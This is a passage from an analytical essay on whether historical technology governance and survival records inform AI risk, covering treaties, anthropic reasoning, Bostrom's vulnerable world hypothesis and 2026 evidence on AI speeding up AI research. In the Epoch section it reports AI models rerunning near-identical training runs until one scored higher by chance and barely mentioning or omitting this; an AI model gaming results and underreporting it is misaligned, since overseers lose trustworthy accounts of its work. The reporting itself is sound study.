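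The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and inspection would be harder than it is for nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and audit. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become a million in ten hours, so a government does not need to keep a stockpile for inspectors to count. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

This uncertainty also made cheating more tempting. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States had never stopped its own biological weapons program. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had ended the program.

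Talks on a binding inspection system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a new attempt in Geneva in August 2026, where the chairman warned that artificial intelligence could now help to design viruses never seen in nature. Delegates had agreed, at least informally, on about 93% of a draft text, and their last scheduled session starts on 7 December. Even if they finish, the draft would set up further talks about verification, not an inspection system.

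CBW Events credits the Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports no documented case since 1975 of one country attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty probably strengthened the norm against these weapons, but germs are also slow and hard to aim, so most armies may never have wanted them. Even the Soviet Union, which was violating the treaty the whole time, did not use its biological weapons against another country.

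### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

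The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone loss. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

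The Montreal Protocol used both trade restrictions and aid to encourage countries to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and the treaty later restricted CFC sales to them and trade with them in products such as refrigerators. Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the treaty's limits, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund.

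Industry accepted limits on CFCs because substitutes were within reach, but the prospect of a treaty also gave companies a reason to develop them. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. It dropped its opposition to limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

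Air measurements can reveal illegal CFC production. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The authorities there cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

The ozone layer is now recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025) reported that the 2024 Antarctic hole was smaller than those of the previous four years. Its maximum ozone deficit was 46.1 million tonnes, below the 1990–2020 average. Natural variation partly explains this, but the long-term trend is also toward recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Earth & I's *An Eco-Success Story*.

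Governments acted two years after the discovery of the ozone hole and 13 years after the prediction of ozone loss. Even so, the Antarctic ozone layer is not projected to return to its 1980 state until about 2066, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Governments acted before most of the possible damage occurred, but too late to prevent the hole. The ozone layer can repair itself, so their delay did not cause permanent damage.

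### Gene-edited children

Biologists tried to repeat Asilomar when the new tool CRISPR made it practical to edit the genes of human embryos. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the call for a ban, notes that both efforts went from private discussions to a published appeal and then a conference. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

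In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already forbade such work but carried no serious penalty. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans and had not alerted any authority.

After worldwide condemnation, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, so the violation led at least one country to turn a weak norm into an enforceable law. But the children will carry the changes for life and could pass them on, and the public found out largely because He wanted recognition for his work.

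### Mirror bacteria

The newest warning is about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions of DNA and proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their defences. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

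In December 2024 an international group of scientists described these dangers in the journal *Science*. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their article. They called for a moratorium and a public debate. Some of them had once hoped to create mirror life themselves but gave up that goal. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believe no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

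Holding off on building mirror cells sacrifices little at present. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think the technology is more than ten years away, and it identifies only two American grants for the work, worth nearly $4 million together. Chemists can also make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without building a living cell.

Scientific bodies have so far responded mainly with meetings and reports. The Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have held discussions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that keeping the methods secret would not work, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that prevention has to include China. A voluntary moratorium may be enough while nobody is able to break it, but it will be a weaker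 safeguard if the work becomes cheap.

### When people can act early

| Case | Who could do it | Safer alternative | How a violation comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing in 1974 | A small group of laboratories | Weakened bacteria | Researchers publish |
| Biological weapons | Governments with modern microbiology | Other weapons | Defectors or accidents |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical companies | New refrigerants and propellants | Measurements of the air |
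| Gene-edited babies | A fertility clinic with a gene-editing specialist | For many inherited diseases, testing embryos | The scientist announces it |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Mirror molecules made chemically | No established method |

Early restraint worked best where few people had to agree, waiting required little sacrifice, a substitute existed and others could detect violations. Ease of detection best explains why the Montreal Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention turned out so differently. Both treaties eventually gained nearly universal support, but CFC production leaves traces that can be measured in the atmosphere, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

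The damage a single violator can do also matters. The illegal Chinese factories slowed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, and the authorities had time to stop them. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, one release could be irreversible, so a ban that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol might not be enough.

Detection also takes preparation. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* dates the international ozone monitoring network to 1957, 17 years before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer. Mirror bacteria would be harder to detect, because the standard tests for microbes copy DNA with natural enzymes, which cannot copy mirror-image DNA.

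## What surviving past transitions shows about rare catastrophes

A ban on mirror bacteria would have to work before the first release. Few of the rules in the earlier cases came that early.

| Technology | Harm | Response lag | What the delay left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Religious conflict in the Holy Roman Empire | 127 years to a lasting settlement | Perhaps a fifth of the population dead, but states still able to negotiate |
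| Factories | Overwork of children in British cotton mills | 31 years | Injured and exhausted workers in a growing economy |
| Boilers | Explosions on American steamboats | 28 years | Thousands dead, with river traffic still growing |
| Nuclear weapons | Fallout from tests | About 9 years | Radioactive carbon that has since declined |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear war | Nobody can calculate it | No war since 1945 |
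| Gene splicing | Escape of a dangerous microbe | None, because rules came first | No known injury |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Antarctic ozone hole | 2 years after its discovery | A hole that should close around 2066 |

How quickly governments reduce a harm seems to depend more on the kind of harm than on the century. The two short lags concern fallout and ozone loss, which scientists could measure in the air. Misuse of personal data online has gone on for at least eight years without a rule that clearly reduced it.

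Rules for printing, factories and boilers took a long time to arrive, but they started working before the harm became irreversible, which matters most. A large nuclear war could do permanent damage within hours, so rules against it must work before the first failure. Rules for gene splicing did come before any failure, but the danger proved small.

Makrehchi partly accepts this limit. He writes that past disruptions were "historically absorbed into new institutional frameworks", but exempts AI's tail risks from this pattern. Someone less worried could argue that because people survived all seven of his transitions, AI's tail risks are small too.

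### How much seven survivals can prove

Suppose each of the seven transitions had the same chance of destroying the civilisation that went through it. If that chance was 1%, people had a 93% chance of surviving all seven. At 10% each, they had a 48% chance, and at 35% each, about 5%. Statisticians conventionally reject an assumption only if it makes the observed result less than 5% likely. By that standard, known as 95% confidence, seven survivals rule out only risks above about 35% per transition:

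highest risk not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

The real risk may have been far lower, but seven cases are too few to show it. Excluding the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, which were not technologies, leaves five cases and raises the upper limit on the risk to 45%. Even with seventy survivals, the limit would be about 4%.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, so no failures in seven trials gives a risk of 1 in 9 for the next transition. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which implies an even chance that the invention of writing would end civilisation. Another standard assumption gives more weight to very low and very high risks, and produces an estimate of 1 in 16. With so few cases, the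 estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption.

There are more trials for nuclear weapons if each year counts as one. When an event has not happened in a fairly large number of trials, three divided by that number is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability per trial. For eighty-one years without nuclear war, that limit is about 3.7% a year.

| Assumed chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
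|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The record is evidence against the highest of these risks but barely helps distinguish between the other two, even though they imply very different chances of a nuclear war over a century. Lowering the upper limit on the risk to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

These calculations also assume that every trial carries the same risk and that one result does not affect the next. But only one country had nuclear weapons before 1949, and October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. If five crises carried nearly all the danger, the record contains only five trials, and the upper limit on the risk is 45% per crisis. A count of wars also leaves out the evidence from the close calls of 1961, 1962 and 1983. And the past average may be a poor guide now that no treaty limits the two largest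 arsenals.

The seven transitions are even less alike. Writing could not have killed everyone, so surviving it is almost no evidence about the danger of nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons are the only one of the seven that could have destroyed civilisation worldwide, there has been one trial, and it is still going on. These differences can also make the estimates too high. People know enough about what writing can do to rule out a 35% risk of catastrophe from it without statistics.

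Understanding how a technology works can therefore be a better guide to its risks than a short run of survivals, provided the understanding is right. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. The explosion covered a Japanese fishing crew in fallout. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation and not the earlier one.

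### Records that only survivors can read

A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so any society that studies its own past will find that it has survived so far, whether it was safe or extremely lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped them out. They wrote mainly about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from old craters and ash.

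The main example from Ćirković and colleagues is a huge eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 100 such planets. Fifty have no eruption. The other fifty do, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, of which only five, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true risk of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate survivors would estimate from their planets' histories. The gap is larger for deadlier eruptions. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we can have no confidence in estimates from history.

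Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this calculation runs in the wrong direction, because it starts with a known risk and derives what survivors will see. Real observers have to infer the risk from what they have seen, and their long survival is evidence that the risk is low.

A larger set of imaginary planets shows the difference. Half are dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, and half are safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. On both kinds, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

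| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 139 | about 39,100 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 54 | about 3,860 |

Inhabited dangerous planets have had one eruption on average, as Ćirković and colleagues' figure implies. But hardly any dangerous planets are still inhabited, so observers who find one eruption in 11 periods are about 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet as on a dangerous one. On the safer planet, the true risk matches the frequency they observed. Thomas says the 5.5-fold correction doesn't account for this.

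Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's eruptions. No eruption on Earth could have prevented her from existing, so she has no reason to correct for her own survival. A person on Earth knows the same facts about eruptions, so he argues that the two should reach the same estimate. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, and his answer depends partly on which view is right. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tentatively reached the same conclusion.

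Thomas's argument is more convincing, but it is of little use for the seven transitions. Survival is strong evidence only when the record is long, and he grants that people have little evidence about catastrophes that a new technology would cause.

How the cases are chosen also matters. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that is little evidence for the diet, because he chose only people who had lived that long. If he had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, the result would be impressive. Makrehchi picked famous past upheavals, which is closer to choosing people who have already reached 100.

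### Who absorbed the shock

One of his seven events did destroy civilisations. Perhaps 50 to 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, though estimates range from under 10 million to over 100 million. By many estimates, the population fell by about 90% over the next century or so. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the Spanish counted only about 26,000 native Taíno in 1514, and in 1548 a Spanish chronicler doubted that 500 were left. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, and the Spanish executed the last Inca ruler in 1572.

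Makrehchi acknowledges "massive demographic shifts" but says that "evolving state and market dynamics" absorbed them. Those were mainly European states and markets. Bostrom counts Europe's ships and weapons among the inventions that destroyed civilisations other than the ones that invented them. If the Columbian Exchange counts as one failure among seven transitions, Laplace's rule gives a 2 in 9 risk of failure for the next transition, and the upper 95% confidence limit on that risk rises from 35% to about 52%.

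The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within about five years. In 1351 the English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but workers were so scarce that wages rose anyway. A century later, an English labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. In Egypt, too few villagers survived to maintain the irrigation canals, and living standards seem to have fallen. In many German-speaking towns, people accused Jews of poisoning the wells and massacred them. In Strasbourg they did so in February 1349, before the plague had arrived.

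Europe absorbed the Black Death in the sense that its kingdoms and its Church outlasted it. But the survival of institutions doesn't show how many people died, or whether the gains went to the people who had suffered the losses.

### A black ball in the urn

Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet pulled out a black ball, and Bostrom says this is because "we have just been lucky", not because of careful policy.

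In his main example, he imagines that nuclear bombs had been so easy to make that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries in the world, and physics students would keep rediscovering the method. If only one person in ten million were willing to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people.

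The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes how it governs itself. Bostrom calls the present arrangement "semi-anarchic" because police cannot reliably stop people before they act, governments cannot reliably solve global problems together, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

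He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The collapse in the Americas killed perhaps a tenth of humanity and would narrowly miss that threshold, although it ended whole civilisations.

| How a technology could bring devastation | Bostrom's imagined case | Why reality has been milder |
|---|---|---|
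| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Bomb material is hard to produce |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Missile submarines that an enemy can easily track | Submarines are hard to find, so a victim could retaliate |
| Many people each do a little damage | Global warming of 15–20°C | The climate is less sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| The technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Physicists have found the risk negligible |

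Most entries in the last column are facts about nature, which is the best support for Bostrom's remark about luck. But people chose to put missiles in submarines, and treaties probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković answers that luck is hard to prove and that drawing balls from an urn is a crude model of invention. New technologies build on older ones, so researchers could map where the dangerous ones lie and avoid them. The warnings about CFCs and mirror bacteria show that scientists can sometimes do this, but they can also fail to foresee a discovery that is close. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this in a newspaper, went for a walk and thought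 of the nuclear chain reaction.

Other critics doubt the danger from individuals because, as *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out, few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people, and he cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Ćirković adds that the number of such people can change. He thinks totalitarian governments and ideologies produce many of them, so resisting totalitarianism would reduce the risk.

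*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) makes a more optimistic objection, arguing that faster progress can lower the risk by producing protective technologies sooner. Good enough vaccines and masks, for example, could protect people from an engineered virus without mass surveillance. A critic in the paper's online discussion replied that a defence must be deployed as well as invented, and may have to work everywhere, all the time, against an attacker who may need to use a weapon only once. Tabarrok answered that much depends on cost, and that a virus that costs $5 per infection might be manageable if a dose of vaccine costs $1.

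Nobody can say in general whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI tools built for defence can also help attackers, and cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology.

Bostrom argues that a general ability to cope with black balls would require far stronger policing and global government, including worldwide surveillance if individuals could cause mass destruction. He recognises that surveillance has dangers of its own. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to this remedy because they fear that a powerful elite would decide what counts as a threat and call its own interests those of humanity. Their objection is a strong reason to distrust the remedy, but the world could be vulnerable even if every remedy were terrible.

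Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it is true. The statistics support this claim, since a short run of safe inventions cannot rule out a dangerous one. They do not support his stronger statement that humanity has just been lucky, because eighty-one years without nuclear war would be unsurprising if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and not very surprising if it were 1%.

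### Reassuring analogies and failed prophecies

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts the way people choose historical comparisons. When they are uncertain, they look to the past and settle on a story with a comforting ending, which they often leave unstated. In these stories, fascism lost the war and governments managed the nuclear arms race. People talk more about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima. Tooze thinks this habit makes them underestimate how dangerous and how new the present is.

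He rejects the popular comparison between the Manhattan Project and the race to build AI, because private fortunes and debt are paying for AI. He repeats a colleague's observation that cancelling the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market.

Some writers openly draw a reassuring conclusion from history. The title of *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary by Schlott (2026), continues "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse".

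Tooze's argument is a reason to check the cases, but it doesn't refute them, because a comforting comparison may still be accurate. In Makrehchi's list, the Columbian Exchange fits Tooze's description best, because it was a catastrophe for most of the people who went through it and its ending is reassuring only from the winners' point of view.

People have also wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, and von Foerster's date for an infinite population passed last month. How much these failures prove depends on how confident the forecasters were. If someone announces a 50% chance of doom ten times, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 1 in 1,000 if the forecasts were accurate, so survival is strong evidence that the forecaster's method is bad. If each warning was of a 1% chance, survival was about 90% likely even if the warnings were accurate, so it is very weak evidence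 against the method.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a different reply, that people could only find themselves in a world that had not ended. This is the anthropic shadow again, and if Thomas is right, it fails here too, because people may count their survival as evidence even though they could not have observed anything else. The essay also mentions the argument that failed religious prophecies are not evidence about secular forecasts. That is more persuasive, because calculating chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere has little in common with interpreting scripture.

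Some predictions of disaster also fail because people act on them. Governments heeded the warning about CFCs and prevented the worst ozone loss, but someone counting failed predictions could mistake that warning for a false alarm.

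## Whether AI is breaking the historical pattern of progress and growth

History cannot settle how dangerous AI is, but researchers can check whether its progress still follows earlier patterns. Makrehchi proposed five tests for this.

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting how well AI performs | Those predictions fail abruptly across many fields |
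| Self-improvement | People still direct the improvements (implied) | AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight |
| Governance | Audits, testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data remain limits | Abundant computing power and artificial data remove those limits |
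| Absorption | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

Makrehchi thought in 2025 that scaling models, which predict an AI system's performance from the computing power and data that went into it, still worked and that costs still held AI back, though he also saw AI systems succeeding at tasks nobody had expected them to manage. The governance test depends on whether anyone can restrain AI developers, not on how fast they are moving. Much new evidence on the other four tests appeared in 2026.

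### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

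METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

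The self-improvement test also depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

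Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company reaches when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly credit AI for the difference (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In a securities filing amended on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

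A less dramatic explanation for the doubling is a change in how models are trained. In 2024 developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models to reason at length before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that frontier progress roughly doubled in speed at about that time, nearly all because of OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in pace. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the first speedup, because they were not yet good enough. The second could be the same training improvement reaching Anthropic a year later.

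The dates fit this explanation well, and METR thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A one-off improvement in training would leave Anthropic's scores rising along a steeper but straight line, while self-improvement should keep making the line steeper. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried several other trend lines on METR's chart and suspected that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and only recently reached two times. That would be a steepening line, but the error bars are wide, and dprkay allowed that it might all be noise.

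If METR is right about the cause, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra reasons that progress comes from training compute and better training methods. If each had contributed one unit, doubling the total from two units to four while compute still added one would require three units from better methods, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of past progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

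Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula, labour and experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times as fast without more experiments therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

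These numbers depend on the formula being right. If no amount of thinking can replace an experiment, a tenfold speed-up in labour might achieve very little. Counts of code are an even weaker guide. Clark told his audience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But if a researcher used to spend half the week writing code, even instantaneous coding could at most double the work done.

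Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which each improvement speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. This is the same feedback that drives hyperbolic growth, but with AI models instead of people. A fall in births ended hyperbolic population growth. AI developers face no equivalent, since they can copy a model as many times as their chips allow.

### A sudden fall in prediction errors

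OpenAI's data show a larger break, but in a narrower measure, pretraining loss. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code.

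*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If loss is measured with the natural logarithm, as is usual, the effective number of equally likely continuations shrank by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% a year after.

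Loss and capability don't always change together, so a sevenfold change in loss does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. The reverse also seems to happen. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. METR hypothesizes that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

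The loss curve also doesn't show who did the research. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the results of ordinary human work had accumulated and arrived together, and the rapid fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The timing supports gw's account, but ten months of data are too few to show whether the fall is slowing.

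### An experiment in replacing the researcher

METR studied people working with AI, while the research group Epoch AI tested what AI could do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stage of training. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had no internet access and had not seen the paper describing that method.

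On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their recorded reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

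Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. They still fell short of the original result, so the difficulty lay in carrying out a known idea as well as in finding a new one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier study in which agents showed similar weaknesses. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to reviewers' criticism of their findings by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

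Epoch's result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant who could never finish a research project alone can still save a good researcher most of the week. Epoch also tested only one kind of project, and developers have since improved on the models it used. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

Makrehchi's test requires improvement "without human oversight", and AI has not passed it, because people still choose the research questions and check the answers. But progress can accelerate sharply even while people remain in charge of every step, so someone worried about growth should watch the speed of progress, regardless of how much oversight there is.

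### Forecasts that fell short

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

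The acceleration also surprised people close to the research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

When so many forecasts miss in the same direction, the forecasters probably shared a mistaken model. One such mistake is to extrapolate a total without looking at its parts. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. In Hanson's model, farming raised world growth in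 the same way.

None of this amounts to a prediction singularity. The forecasters predicted the right outcome but expected it too late, whereas Smith and Ricardo expected growth to stop. Company leaders expected the outcome too early. The result is mixed on Makrehchi's looser test. Extending the old trend in loss would have failed badly after February, but extending the old trend in the broad capability indexes apparently would not have.

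### Slower growth in chips, faster progress in methods

AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch separately estimated in November that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better, and expected this growth to slow.

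Chips alone do not seem to set the pace of AI progress, which should otherwise have slowed after 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

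Some algorithms also improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that stopped buying chips would miss most of that benefit. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms therefore comes from having more computing power. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, since companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, when little else has changed, but he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

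Computing power still limits AI, as Makrehchi's test for continuity requires, but the limit is looser than the test assumes because better methods can get more out of the same chips. Anyone applying the test would need to know how much more, and most of the evidence on that is inside AI companies.

### Looking for an economic singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, by which he meant a boundary in information technology and AI beyond which economic growth rises rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he proposed:

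- Machines and software (capital) can readily take the place of labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- A rising share of income goes to the owners of capital.
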